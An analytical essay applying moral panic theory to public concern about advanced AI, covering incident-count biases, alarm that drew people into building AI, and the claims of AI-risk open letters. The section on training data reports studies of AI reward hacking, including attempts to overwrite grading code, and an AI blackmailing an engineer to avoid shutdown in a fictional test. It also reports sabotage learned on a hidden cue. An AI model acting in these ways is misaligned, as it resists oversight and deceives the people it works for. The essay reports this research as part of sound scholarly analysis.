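# Moral panic theory and concern about advanced AI

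## What sociologists mean by a moral panic

A moral panic is an episode of heightened concern over a supposed threat to a society's values or interests. Those who use the term judge that the concern exceeds the actual harm. The term comes from the sociology of deviance, the study of rule-breaking and responses to it. Stanley Cohen (1972) established its standard meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a study of two British youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. According to Critcher's (2008) review of the field, *Moral Panic Analysis*, sociologists have since applied it mainly to AIDS, child abuse, drugs, immigration, media violence, street crime and youth deviance. Journalists and politicians also use it, usually to say that other people are overreacting.

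The BFI describes Mods as wearing smart suits and often riding scooters, and Rockers as wearing black leather and riding motorbikes. Over the Easter weekend of 1964, about 1,000 young people came to Clacton, a seaside town in Essex, and some of them fought. The Daily Mail, as reprinted in the Gazette, declared the town "a new high water mark in hooliganism". KentOnline's *When Mods and Rockers clashed on the beach and streets of Margate* recounts that a 17-year-old was stabbed in the back in Margate the same weekend, and that the mayor called for the return of judicial flogging. More fights followed at Whitsun, in May, under headlines such as "Beach Terror". Turner (2024) points out that the national press had lumped all the youths together at Easter and began to describe them as two warring tribes only at Whitsun.

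The size of the reaction puzzled Cohen, who thought it "fundamentally inappropriate" to minor events (quoted in Grinnell College's *What are Moral Panics?*). Parliament toughened a drugs bill it was already considering and passed a law on criminal damage as a direct response. Cohen regarded these measures as at least half ritual. He argued that adults had mixed feelings about the new affluence of the 1960s and directed them at young people who seemed to reject adult ideals, so the response was partly to what the youths stood for. Looking back after fifty years, Bloom (2014), in *Teenage Rampage*, also finds the riots mild and sees in them a real shift in values between the war generation and its children. The alarm was therefore about something real, even if it was not quite the fighting. The harm was also hard to price at the time. When a television reporter asked the chairman of Clacton's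 chamber of trade about the damage, he replied that no sum of money could express it, according to the catalogue entry for the East Anglian Film Archive's *Will Mods and Rockers again invade Clacton this Whitsun?* (1964).

Cohen drew above all on labelling theory. Older sociologists had asked what deviance was and what caused it. Labelling theorists argued that no act is deviant in itself, because people treat the same behaviour differently depending on when and where it happens. They wanted to find out who gets to apply the label. The label can also change behaviour, since a boy whom newspapers and magistrates treat as a dangerous Rocker may begin to act like one. Cohen looked for this effect among the Mods and Rockers but, Critcher reports, had trouble proving it. He found much clearer evidence of a regular pattern in how others reacted to them.

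Cohen defined a moral panic as an occasional period when a condition, an episode or a group of people comes to be seen as a threat to a society's values and interests. The mass media portray the threat in stereotypes, while editors, bishops and politicians take moral positions on it. Accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures, and the authorities find some way of coping. The condition then disappears, drops out of sight or gets worse. The panic may survive only in folklore, or it may lead to changes in the law. Cohen called the people cast as wrongdoers folk devils, and later writers call his account of these stages and agents the processual model.

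That definition, as worded, does not require the reaction to be excessive, but the word "panic" implies that it is. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, notes that Cohen never spells out what he means by "panic" and supplies the dictionary sense: a sudden and excessive alarm that leads people into unwise efforts to protect themselves.

Jock Young, a criminologist in Cohen's circle, had already used the phrase "moral panic" in *The Drugtakers* (1971), his study of drug use in the Notting Hill district of London. He took it from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, according to McLaughlin (2014). Young wanted to know why fairly harmless hippies drew such fury, and he attributed it to moral indignation. People who hold themselves to work and self-restraint, he argued, resent seeing others enjoy unearned pleasures. Garland adds that Cohen and Young belonged to a generation of sociologists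 who often felt closer to the deviants than to the police. He finds two complaints in their use of the term, a factual one that nobody is getting hurt and a normative one that nobody is doing wrong. A critic who calls some fear a moral panic may mean either, and evidence about harm bears only on the factual complaint.

In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), Stuart Hall and four colleagues, including Critcher, say a moral panic occurs when the official reaction to people or events is out of all proportion to the threat; when police chiefs, judges, politicians and editors describe that threat in almost identical terms; and when the media stress sudden increases and novelty beyond what a sober appraisal would support. They studied the thirteen-month British alarm over "mugging" in 1972 and 1973. They claimed that street robbery had not risen, but the criminologist P. J. Waddington later contested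 both their reading of the figures and their view of how people should respond to violent crime. Unlike the everyday definition, theirs concerns what officials and editors do, so a poll of the public could not settle whether an episode meets it.

### The five criteria

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda wanted to define a moral panic by features that an analyst could look for. Their *Moral Panics: The Social Construction of Deviance* (1994) sets out five criteria, and Critcher calls this approach the attributional model. The book grew out of American work on how social problems come to count as problems.

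- Concern: people worry more than before about the conduct of some group and its consequences. Opinion polls, media coverage and lobbying would show it.
- Hostility: people treat the group as an enemy of respectable society. The evidence is a folk devil, a category of people whom headlines, speeches or laws single out as harmful.
- Consensus: society as a whole, or some definite part of it, agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's doing. Similar answers across a population would count in favour, and organised opponents with a rival account would count against.
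- Disproportionality: concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify. Inflated or invented statistics point to it, and so does a refusal to admit that other activities do as much damage or more.
- Volatility: concern erupts and subsides quickly. Coverage or poll answers tracked over time would show the spike, though the same issue may return later.

The American campaign over missing children in the 1980s fits the criteria closely. Early in the decade, campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children disappeared or were abducted in the United States each year. The 1981 murder of Adam Walsh, a Florida boy whose parents became prominent activists, strengthened the campaign, and Congress had passed two related laws by 1984. Polls in the mid-1980s found widespread worry about child safety. The folk devil was the psychopathic stranger. Journalists began to challenge the numbers in 1985, and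 attention declined. The sociologist Joel Best, who told this story in *Threatened Children* (1990), never used the words "moral panic", but Critcher treats the book as a study of one.

Some of the criteria matter more than others. Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that the concept rests on disproportionality, which is also the criterion that critics most doubt anyone can measure. Goode has defended it with the case of the alarm over LSD, where he finds exaggeration and bogus claims. Hostility matters nearly as much. In the preface to the second edition of *Moral Panics* (2009), Goode and Ben-Yehuda list fears of air crashes, rare diseases and the computer fault that experts expected at the turn of the year 2000, among others. They agree that such fears are often excessive, but their theory also requires deviance and morality, in the form of a folk devil whom people hold responsible. A society can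 therefore greatly overestimate the danger of a software fault without being in a moral panic about it.

The same book widens the concept in two ways. First, "panic" is a metaphor, so fear, avoidance and condemnation of the folk devil are enough. Second, a moral panic seldom grips a whole society. It usually breaks out in particular sectors, while others see little reason for alarm. This makes the consensus criterion fairly easy to meet, perhaps too easy, since the members of almost any alarmed group agree with one another about the threat.

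### Where the two models differ

Cohen's model and Goode and Ben-Yehuda's both treat moral panics as extreme cases of the ordinary process by which a society constructs its social problems, and both expect panics to have lasting effects on the law. They disagree about the media's role. Cohen considers the media central because they sometimes start a panic and no one else can start one without them. In Goode and Ben-Yehuda's 1994 account, the media mostly carry other people's claims. This difference has narrowed since Critcher described it. In 2009 Goode and Ben-Yehuda admitted that they had left out a chapter on the media by oversight, and they called the media perhaps the principal actor in a moral panic.

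The disagreement about the state's role has been more lasting. In Cohen's model, the police, courts, politicians and others with power to act on a threat, whom he calls the control culture, help construct the panic as well as respond to it. Goode and Ben-Yehuda give elites a marginal role. They focus on the social movements, religious groups and professional associations that campaign about a problem, and they think the outcome depends on whether these campaigners' claims persuade the public. Cohen also includes campaigners, whom he calls moral entrepreneurs, but as one of four sets of agents, alongside the media, the control culture and the public. When analysing the language of a panic, followers of Goode and Ben-Yehuda study the rhetoric of particular campaigns, while followers of Cohen or Hall look for a larger ideology behind it, such as law and order.

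A researcher studying concern about AI would look for evidence mainly in newsrooms, ministries and courts under the processual model, and mainly in campaign groups and polls under the attributional model. Critcher recommends treating either model as an ideal type, a simplified pattern for starting an analysis, so a partial fit would itself be informative.

### What the criteria leave out

Garland finds the five criteria useful but thinks they miss two things essential to Cohen's idea. One is the moral dimension of the reaction, especially the soul-searching, in which people ask what has become of them that such a thing could happen. The other is the belief that the conduct is a symptom of a wider problem with, for example, the family, the schools or the nation.

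Garland's example is a run of shootings in London in early 2007 that killed five people, some of them teenagers at home. Tony Blair, then prime minister, asked the country not to treat the deaths as a metaphor for British society. Alan Duncan, an opposition spokesman, did treat them that way. He said that Britain needed to be "recivilized" and listed national failings that ranged from binge drinking and burglary to asthma and a shortage of organ donors. Police figures at the time showed murder and gun crime falling, although Garland concedes in a note that murders had risen over the previous two decades. Asthma has no connection with guns, so it belongs on Duncan's list only if the shootings stand for a general decline.

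Garland's two additions usefully make the concept harder to satisfy. Under the five criteria alone, a short and exaggerated scare about almost any disliked group would qualify. Garland's additions also require the analyst to find people who believe that a way of life is in danger. The drawback is that such beliefs are difficult to document. Garland reports criminologist Paul Rock's complaint that moral panic studies often assert background anxieties without showing that they exist.

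### Four objects of concern about AI

Advanced AI here means the most capable current systems and the more capable ones their developers are trying to build. People have several different concerns about it, and moral panic theory may fit some of them better than others.

One concern about advanced AI is loss of control, the fear that people will be unable to direct or stop it, with human extinction or permanent disempowerment as the worst outcome. The harm lies in the future, so no record of past cases can show how large it is. Garland contrasts moral panics, which express anxious disapproval of a moral threat, with reactions to nuclear disaster or global warming, which express fearful uncertainty about a material hazard. Fear of extinction initially resembles the second kind of reaction. Garland also warns that people who start by worrying about a danger to life often end by questioning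 the morality of a way of life. Fear of AI could likewise turn into a moral judgement on the people who build it.

Job loss is also a material concern, and at least part of the fear can be checked against employment and wage records. It affects status too. The deep causes of moral panics that Garland collects from the literature include threats to existing hierarchies and the effect of social change on established ways of life, and a worker whose skill has lost its value faces both.

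Among concerns about AI, the worry about children and learning most resembles the classic moral panics. People worry, for example, that chatbots will do pupils' homework or take the place of their friends. Critcher finds threats to children, or from young people, throughout the history of moral panics. This worry also involves conduct that people can disapprove of, and one copied essay can easily be taken as a sign that a generation is in decline. These similarities don't show that the worry is exaggerated. Philip Jenkins, a historian of several moral panics, set out to debunk the alarm over child pornography on the internet but concluded that the problem was real and neglected.

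Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run, raise different objections, about electricity, water, noise and land. Much of the impact is local and can be measured. A moral panic can also be local, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda include the hunt for homosexual men in Boise, Idaho, in 1955 and 1956 among their examples. But a dispute over a water supply may involve no deviant and no moral threat, in which case the theory hardly applies.

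Public and expert concern about the same object may score differently on every criterion. Newspaper readers might be frightened and forget within a month while researchers stay worried for years, or the public might agree about a danger that divides specialists. Experts also fit awkwardly into the theory. In Cohen's definition they pronounce on an alarm that has already begun, and in Hall's they are officials who repeat one another. An analyst who wants to show that public concern is excessive will normally compare it with what specialists believe. If the specialists are also alarmed, that comparison may show no excess, and the analyst has to judge their reasons directly.

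## How reaction feeds the thing it reacts to

In Cohen's processual model, the reaction to an incident can change how people behave or what they report, which then seems to justify more reaction. Sociologists call this deviancy amplification. The reaction may produce more deviance or only more recorded deviance, and the difference matters for AI because a list of incidents can grow quickly while the underlying conduct stays the same.

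### From one incident to the next

The sequence begins when something disrupts ordinary life, as the fights at Clacton did. The media then produce what Cohen calls an inventory, a first account of what happened. Critcher lists three processes in it: exaggeration and distortion of who did or said what, prediction of dire consequences if nobody acts, and symbolisation, in which the words "Mod" and "Rocker" come to signify a threat by themselves. In Cohen's view, journalists do this without conspiring, because they look for events that disturb the social order and already have a rough idea of what such behaviour is like, who engages in it and why.

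The inventory leads to sensitisation, a heightened readiness to notice and report events as instances of the threat. A scuffle outside a dance hall might have gone unremarked in March 1964 but been reported as a Mods and Rockers incident in June. Police, magistrates and politicians become sensitised too. They find evidence of widespread deviance, so one seaside town's problem becomes a national one, and they call for draconian measures. The public need not be especially gullible for this to happen. In his discussions with members of the public, Cohen was interested in how they could accept the basic media images while remaining sceptical about them.

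In the last step, the label affects the people it is applied to. If labelling theory was right, the press's talk of warring tribes should have changed how Mods and Rockers saw themselves. Someone who went to Clacton at Easter because his friends were going might then have gone to Margate in May to fight Rockers, and his fight would start a new round. Cohen distrusted models with fixed stages, and Critcher stresses that the sequence can break off or change course.

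The criminologist Leslie Wilkins described this loop before Cohen did, in *Social Deviance* (1964). He argued that labelling and shaming people to stamp out slight deviance can push them to the margins of society, where they deviate further and draw more disapproval. Young applied the idea to drug policing in *The Drugtakers* (1971), which according to McLaughlin was one of the first accounts of how news coverage affects the way police think and work. Young argued that media and police together achieve a "translation of stereotypes into actuality, of fantasy into reality". Publicity also attracts recruits. Would-be hippies learned how to dress, think and behave from newspapers that condemned the hippies, and the condemnation was part of the attraction.

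Sensitisation can make a reaction appear to increase the behaviour it targets even when that behaviour has not changed. Suppose 100 incidents happen every year and people report 20% of them. If publicity raises the reporting rate to 60%, the recorded count triples from 20 to 60. Even if the number of incidents fell by half, to 50, the recorded count would still rise to 30.

### Counting AI incidents

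The AI Incident Database, a public list of harms and near-harms involving AI, is open to this effect because it depends on news coverage. Members of the public submit reports, and editors merge those about the same event into one entry. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024 and had already passed the 2024 total in the first ten months of 2025. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told him that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. A post on the database's site lists political bias, conflicts of interest and readers' tastes among the influences on which incidents make the news.

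According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident gets into such a list only if somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure, the record reaches somebody who reports it, the database picks up the report, and the report fits the database's scope. Biases at each of these four steps multiply. If each step lets through 67% of cases, about 20% of incidents end up on the list. If each lets through 88%, about 60% do. These percentages are again invented, but they show that a moderate increase in alertness at each step is enough to produce the tripling in the earlier example. The incidents most likely to get through are dramatic, novel, plainly about AI and experienced by articulate English speakers. A typical example is a chatbot exchange that shocks an American user and goes viral.

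Changes within the database are equally hard to interpret. Booth reports that entries about AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while entries about harmful interactions between people and computers rose, including cases of delusion after long use of a chatbot. Sensitisation would produce this pattern, since a family that has read about one such case will more readily suspect a chatbot in the next. Greater use of chatbots would too, and a count of news stories cannot separate the two effects.

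*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Abraham, Chen and colleagues, including the database's founder, Sean McGregor, tests the database against an outside record. It uses self-driving cars because California requires companies to report incidents to its motor vehicle department. The researchers defined six phases in the life of an AI incident problem and tried to infer the current phase from the database alone. Agreement with the phases in the mandatory record was close to chance, at 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts who read the same data did better and found changes that the statistics missed. The paper concludes that incident counts alone cannot measure risk, because they mix the rate of harm with deployment scale, reporting delays and media attention.

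MIT, whose tracker sorts the database's entries by type of risk, also warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample, and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* presents its findings as patterns in media coverage. Anyone who cites these counts as a direct measure of growing danger therefore claims more than the people who compile them do.

The lists also leave out a great deal. Atherton told Booth that all the reporting in the world captures only a fraction of the harm people experience. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, public attention inflates the count, but individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, and under-reporting probably far outweighs the inflation. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that news-based lists probably miss technical incidents, such as an AI system covertly working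 against its instructions, because few of them make emotive human stories. The criminologists Mark Button and Martin Tunley call the opposite of amplification "deviancy attenuation". Their example is fraud. Police devote few resources to it, so they investigate few cases, which confirms their belief that it is a minor problem.

A list of incidents can overstate how fast they are increasing while understating how many there are. In the invented case, recorded incidents tripled while the actual number stayed the same, and the list still missed 40 incidents out of 100. A rising count of AI incidents is therefore weak evidence that AI systems are behaving worse, and no evidence that journalists made the problem up. Mandatory reporting would keep the share of incidents that are reported steadier, but Booth notes that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI require reports of only the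 most serious ones.

### Does labelling change the labelled?

It is much harder to show that reaction changes what people do than that it changes what gets recorded. Cohen struggled to prove a change in conduct even for the Mods and Rockers. Garland reports that Cohen conceded in the introduction to his book's third edition that reaction by no means always amplifies deviance. Garland thinks a panic may halt the deviance, amplify it or turn it into something else, depending on the balance of forces and the choices people make. Condemnation has sometimes led single mothers, gay men and people with HIV to organise politically, which changed these groups without making them the menace that alarmed people had described.

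Garland prefers the philosopher Ian Hacking's broader idea of a looping effect, in which social reaction interacts with the thing people are reacting to and transforms it. Amplification is the special case in which the thing becomes more like its frightening description. Hacking mainly had people in mind, because they can learn how others classify them and adjust. He contrasts them with quarks, which are unaffected by what physicists call them.

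AI does not fit neatly on either side of that contrast. The people at the companies that build it can respond to alarm in the ordinary way. The systems themselves learn from text, including text about AI, so a description of AI can alter a later system without anything like shame or defiance. These are two possible feedback loops, with different kinds of evidence for each.

### Alarm that recruits builders

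Warnings about advanced AI may have drawn talented people and money into building it. The most obvious possible example is the founding of OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk had suggested a few months earlier that AI was probably our biggest existential threat. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public through their litigation, Altman argued that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. That December the two men helped found OpenAI and announced $1 billion in pledges.

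The pattern recurred when a group of OpenAI staff who worried about safety left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic has since argued that some of the most important safety research requires access to the most capable models, an argument that gives a company concerned with safety a reason to build them.

So fear did motivate some people and some funding. How much difference it made is far less certain, because nobody can know what would have happened without the warnings. Founders have an interest in describing their motives flatteringly, and ambition and scientific curiosity would have led them in the same direction. Google was already pursuing the technology, which was why Altman was worried. Much of the later money came from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had strong commercial reasons to invest. The founding histories support the claim that alarm influenced who built advanced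 AI and perhaps how soon, but they do not show that nobody would have built it otherwise.

This loop also differs from Cohen's. His folk devils responded to other people's condemnation, whereas some of the people who raised the alarm about AI went on to build it at OpenAI and Anthropic. Young's point about publicity fits better, since ambitious engineers who hear that a technology could overpower humanity also learn that it is important. Garland describes a more calculated version from the British dance scene, where Acid House record producers tried to provoke a moral panic about the drug Ecstasy for the free publicity. The founding of the AI companies can be explained without any such calculation, because a sincere warning can also attract the wrong people, or attract the right people to a project that turns out badly.

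### Training on stories of dangerous AI

Researchers can test the other possibility in a laboratory. Developers make a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in two main steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers adjust it to behave as a helpful assistant. If the pretraining text mostly portrays AI as deceitful and power-hungry, a model continuing a passage about an AI assistant may produce deceit and power-seeking. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against what the developers intended.

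In January 2025, Anthropic published an early test, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues. Reward hacking is when a system earns a high score by violating the point of its task. The team generated one set of documents that described Claude, Anthropic's model, as prone to reward hacking, and another that described it as never doing it. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. In the largest model tested, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. One of the other models showed no rise, and the team could not explain why.

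Realistic post-training then almost entirely removed the most serious effects, including attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's work. Slight increases in milder reward hacking remained. Hu and colleagues called the work preliminary and acknowledged using an unusually large volume of text on a single theme. Their result shows that training a model on descriptions of a behavior can change how it acts, but not whether the ordinary internet contains enough such text to matter.

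*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question more directly by comparing four versions of a fairly small model (6.9 billion parameters) that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most discussion of AI removed, along with hostile depictions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly (for one version) or well (for the other).

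The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The researchers had written their artificial documents around some of these scenarios and left the rest out, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
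| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The gap between the first two rows is the best available evidence that existing discussion of AI affects how models behave. It does not show the effect of alarm alone, because the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion. Adding documents about misbehaving AI had a modest effect that disappeared on the held-out scenarios, while adding documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect that carried over to those scenarios.

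After post-training, the version with extra documents about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned option less often than the version with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added such documents only late in training, however, some of the increase in misaligned choices lasted through post-training. The benefit of the favourable documents also lasted. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with those documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the version with ordinary text. The study has considerable limits. The models were well behind the best available, the team could not afford to repeat each training run, and picking one of two options is very different from carrying out a plan.

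Researchers at OpenAI then tried the same documents on a stronger model and reported the results in March 2026 in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training because it might have hidden the effect.

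On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three copies finished in the expected order, though closer together than in the earlier study. On most conversation-based tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests that required the model to act, such as facing impossible coding tasks without cheating, the three did not differ significantly on average. The copy trained on misbehaving AI even scored higher on one measure of concern for human well-being. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have made alignment more salient. They also caution that they may have used too little text, or added it at the wrong point. Still, this is the most realistic test of the hypothesis so far, and it found little evidence of the loop.

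Anthropic draws a bolder conclusion about its own models. In an earlier fictional test, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider several explanations and favour one in which safety training did not cover such situations, so the model acted as pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to act in a dramatic story. They think it most likely learned those expectations from science fiction. In a related test, a model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is consistent with safety training having tied good conduct to the Claude character. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

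The company's public statement went further. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil. The drop from 65% to 19% shows that adding good examples helps, but that could be true whatever caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also achieved large improvements with a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users about ethical dilemmas. A direct test would remove the text portraying AI as evil and leave the rest of the training unchanged. Tice and colleagues came closest to that, on a much smaller model.

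Models may also learn bad behavior from text that is not a reaction to them. HAL 9000 dates from 1968, so science fiction of that kind cannot be a reaction to anything that current AI systems have done. The bad examples need not involve machines either. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained on 6,000 stories about human characters took on traits of the characters who most resembled the assistant. They learned to sabotage on a hidden cue even when fewer than 2% of the stories showed sabotage. If stories about villainous humans can have this effect, silence about dangerous AI would not remove it.

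For the loop to be complete, alarm about real systems would also have to add enough text to change later ones. Reports of blackmail tests and of the 2026 incidents involving AI agents could well enter future training data. Kutasov and colleagues were aware of this problem and noted that the models they used had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its blackmail test. But none of these experiments traced the whole loop from a model's misconduct, through the public reaction, to a worse model. They tested only the last part, and the effect was sometimes harmful, sometimes absent and occasionally beneficial. These mixed results fit Hacking's looping effect better than amplification.

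### A larger threat, not an imaginary one

When a reaction changes conduct, critics are wrong to treat the self-fulfilling fear as one that was never about anything, as they sometimes do. That complaint can be fair for sensitisation, where recorded incidents increase but the harm doesn't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 100 fights a year and the public responds as if there were 500. If the response provokes young people into having 300 fights a year, the exaggeration shrinks from fivefold to less than twofold. The original reaction was still excessive, and it made matters worse, but it would be wrong to call the danger imaginary when there are now 300 fights a year.

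Alarm about AI could also make AI more dangerous. If fear led people to found companies that would not otherwise exist, more people are building powerful systems, and whatever risk those systems carry is larger. If stories about treacherous AI make models more treacherous, that treachery is still real. Someone who believes in either effect has good reason to criticise how people have raised the alarm, but also reason to think that advanced AI is more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. The danger would not end with the alarm, because a company founded out of fear can keep training models after its founders stop being afraid, and a finished model does not change when news coverage declines.

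## How AI risk was made into a public problem

A danger can exist for years before anyone outside a small circle treats it as a public problem, and people can mobilise against a danger that barely exists. For a condition to become a public problem, somebody has to assert that it exists, does harm and needs a response. Sociologists called social problems constructionists refer to this as claims-making. Goode and Ben-Yehuda drew on this approach, which suits AI risk because an analyst can study a campaign without first deciding whether the alarm is excessive.

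### From conditions to claims

The sociologists Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse proposed the approach in the article *Social Problems* (1973) and developed it in the book *Constructing Social Problems* (1977). They redefined a social problem as a process in which people make a "putative condition" into a problem by voicing grievances about it. Most of their colleagues treated a social problem as a harmful condition whose size and causes they could measure.

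Schneider writes in *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On* (2018) that Spector and Kitsuse used the word "putative", meaning supposed, to stay agnostic about whether a condition was real. They asked whether a claim was viable, meaning whether people kept it going over time and others took it up, rather than whether it was true. They distinguished the study of organised crime from the study of organised crime as a social problem. Similarly, an engineer can study whether an AI system ignores instructions, while a constructionist studies how that possibility came to worry prime ministers.

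One of Spector and Kitsuse's examples came from the 1970s, when members of the American Psychiatric Association were considering charges that the Soviet Union was having political dissidents diagnosed as mentally ill and sent to hospital. *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems* (Miller, 2018) explains that Spector and Kitsuse wanted to know how groups became involved, what the groups blamed and what evidence they cited, and saw no need to judge whether the charges were correct.

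They also outlined four stages in the development of a social problem. First, groups assert that a condition exists and is offensive. Second, an official agency responds. Third, people complain about the official response, and fourth, they set up alternative institutions. Miller has doubts about this scheme because researchers who follow it tend to choose campaigns that eventually led an institution to act. They give little attention to claims that failed to do so, which makes it hard to say what successful campaigns did differently.

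### Missing children and the parts of a claim

Joel Best used the missing children campaign to show how claims persuade people. He borrowed a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided arguments into grounds, warrants and conclusions. Grounds are the asserted facts about what the problem is, what it looks like and how big it is. Warrants are the reasons why those facts call for action, and conclusions are the actions the claimant wants. *Analyzing the Social Construction of Media Claims*, an article on teaching the method, points out that grounds do not have to be true to work, as long as the audience believes them.

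The campaigners defined "missing children" broadly, counting runaways and children taken by a parent without custody as well as children abducted by strangers. This definition produced the figure of 1.5 million a year. Their examples, however, were horrific crimes such as the murder of Adam Walsh, which were the rarest cases. Together, the figure and the examples could leave parents with something like the impression that strangers were murdering children in enormous numbers, without anyone having to say so.

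Campaigners also circulated a separate estimate of 50,000 abductions by strangers each year. Child Find, the country's oldest missing children organisation, had once strongly supported that figure, but by 1985 it had abandoned it and was putting the number below 600 (Los Angeles Times, 1985). An official study, *Missing, Abducted, Runaway, and Thrownaway Children in America*, later estimated that there had been 200 to 300 "stereotypical kidnappings" in 1988. The campaigners' figure was at least 160 times that. The study also estimated 3,200 to 4,600 abductions by non-relatives under the legal definition and, using broad definitions, 354,100 family abductions and 450,700 runaways. Many children therefore went missing in some sense, but few in the way that frightened people.

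The warrants, that children are priceless and blameless and that the evils threatening them were extreme, were easy to accept. Even an opponent who disputed the number would hardly deny that a kidnapped child deserves rescue. The conclusions were also fairly modest. Critcher reports that the two federal laws set up a national system for recording missing persons and a National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

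### Twenty-two words about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on AI risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes the signatories as leading AI scientists and chief executives. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Best's scheme can be applied to the statement phrase by phrase.

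The only grounds in the Center's sentence are in its opening words, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". They name the worst possible outcome and attribute it to AI, but give no mechanism, date, probability or example. A reader can't tell whether the danger is a machine that escapes control or a terrorist who uses one. The sentence has only a definition, whereas the missing children campaigners had also offered a horrific example and an estimate of the problem's size.

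In an introduction to the statement, its organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to show how many experts shared it. The signatures served as evidence for readers who could not assess an argument about machine intelligence but could see that Hinton had signed. Campaigners could take an estimate from a survey that, as Hoes and Gilardi note, people often cite. The median machine learning researcher in that survey put the chance of an outcome such as extinction, given human-level AI, at 5%. Like the 1.5 million, the 5% is easy to remember and repeat. But investigators could check the 1.5 million against police files and household surveys, whereas the 5% summarises researchers' beliefs about something that has not happened.

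The statement's conclusion, "should be a global priority", does not specify a government, law or deadline. "Mitigating" could describe a research grant as well as a ban. This vagueness is probably why people who disagreed about much else could sign, including some who were building the technology and some who wanted them to stop.

The warrant comes last, in the phrase "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Most readers already accept that governments should act on pandemics and nuclear weapons before the worst happens, and the analogy extends that reasoning to AI. The sentence contains no innocent child and no folk devil, so it is closer to a public health warning than to the missing children campaign. The analogy is also easier to dispute than the innocence of children. Pandemics and nuclear explosions have killed people, so a critic may accept that they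 deserve priority but deny that AI belongs with them.

### From a pause to a ban to a slower pace

Two months before the Center's statement, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit organisation, published an open letter that eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. It was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, and its signatories wanted every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. They described companies racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. They also mentioned propaganda and the automation of jobs, which the May statement left out, and argued that unelected technology leaders should not be making decisions about such systems.

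In October 2025, the same institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

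In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was starting to contribute to its own improvement across the industry. An open letter from July 2026 had a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*.

| Text | Claimant | Main grounds | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Campaign group, with researchers and technology figures | An uncontrolled race; propaganda, job loss, loss of control | Six-month pause in training, or a government moratorium |
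| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Campaign group, with scientists and company heads | Risk of extinction | Make reducing the risk a global priority |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Campaign group, with scientists and figures from left and right | Companies' stated plans to build superintelligence; harms from loss of work to extinction | Prohibition until two conditions are met |
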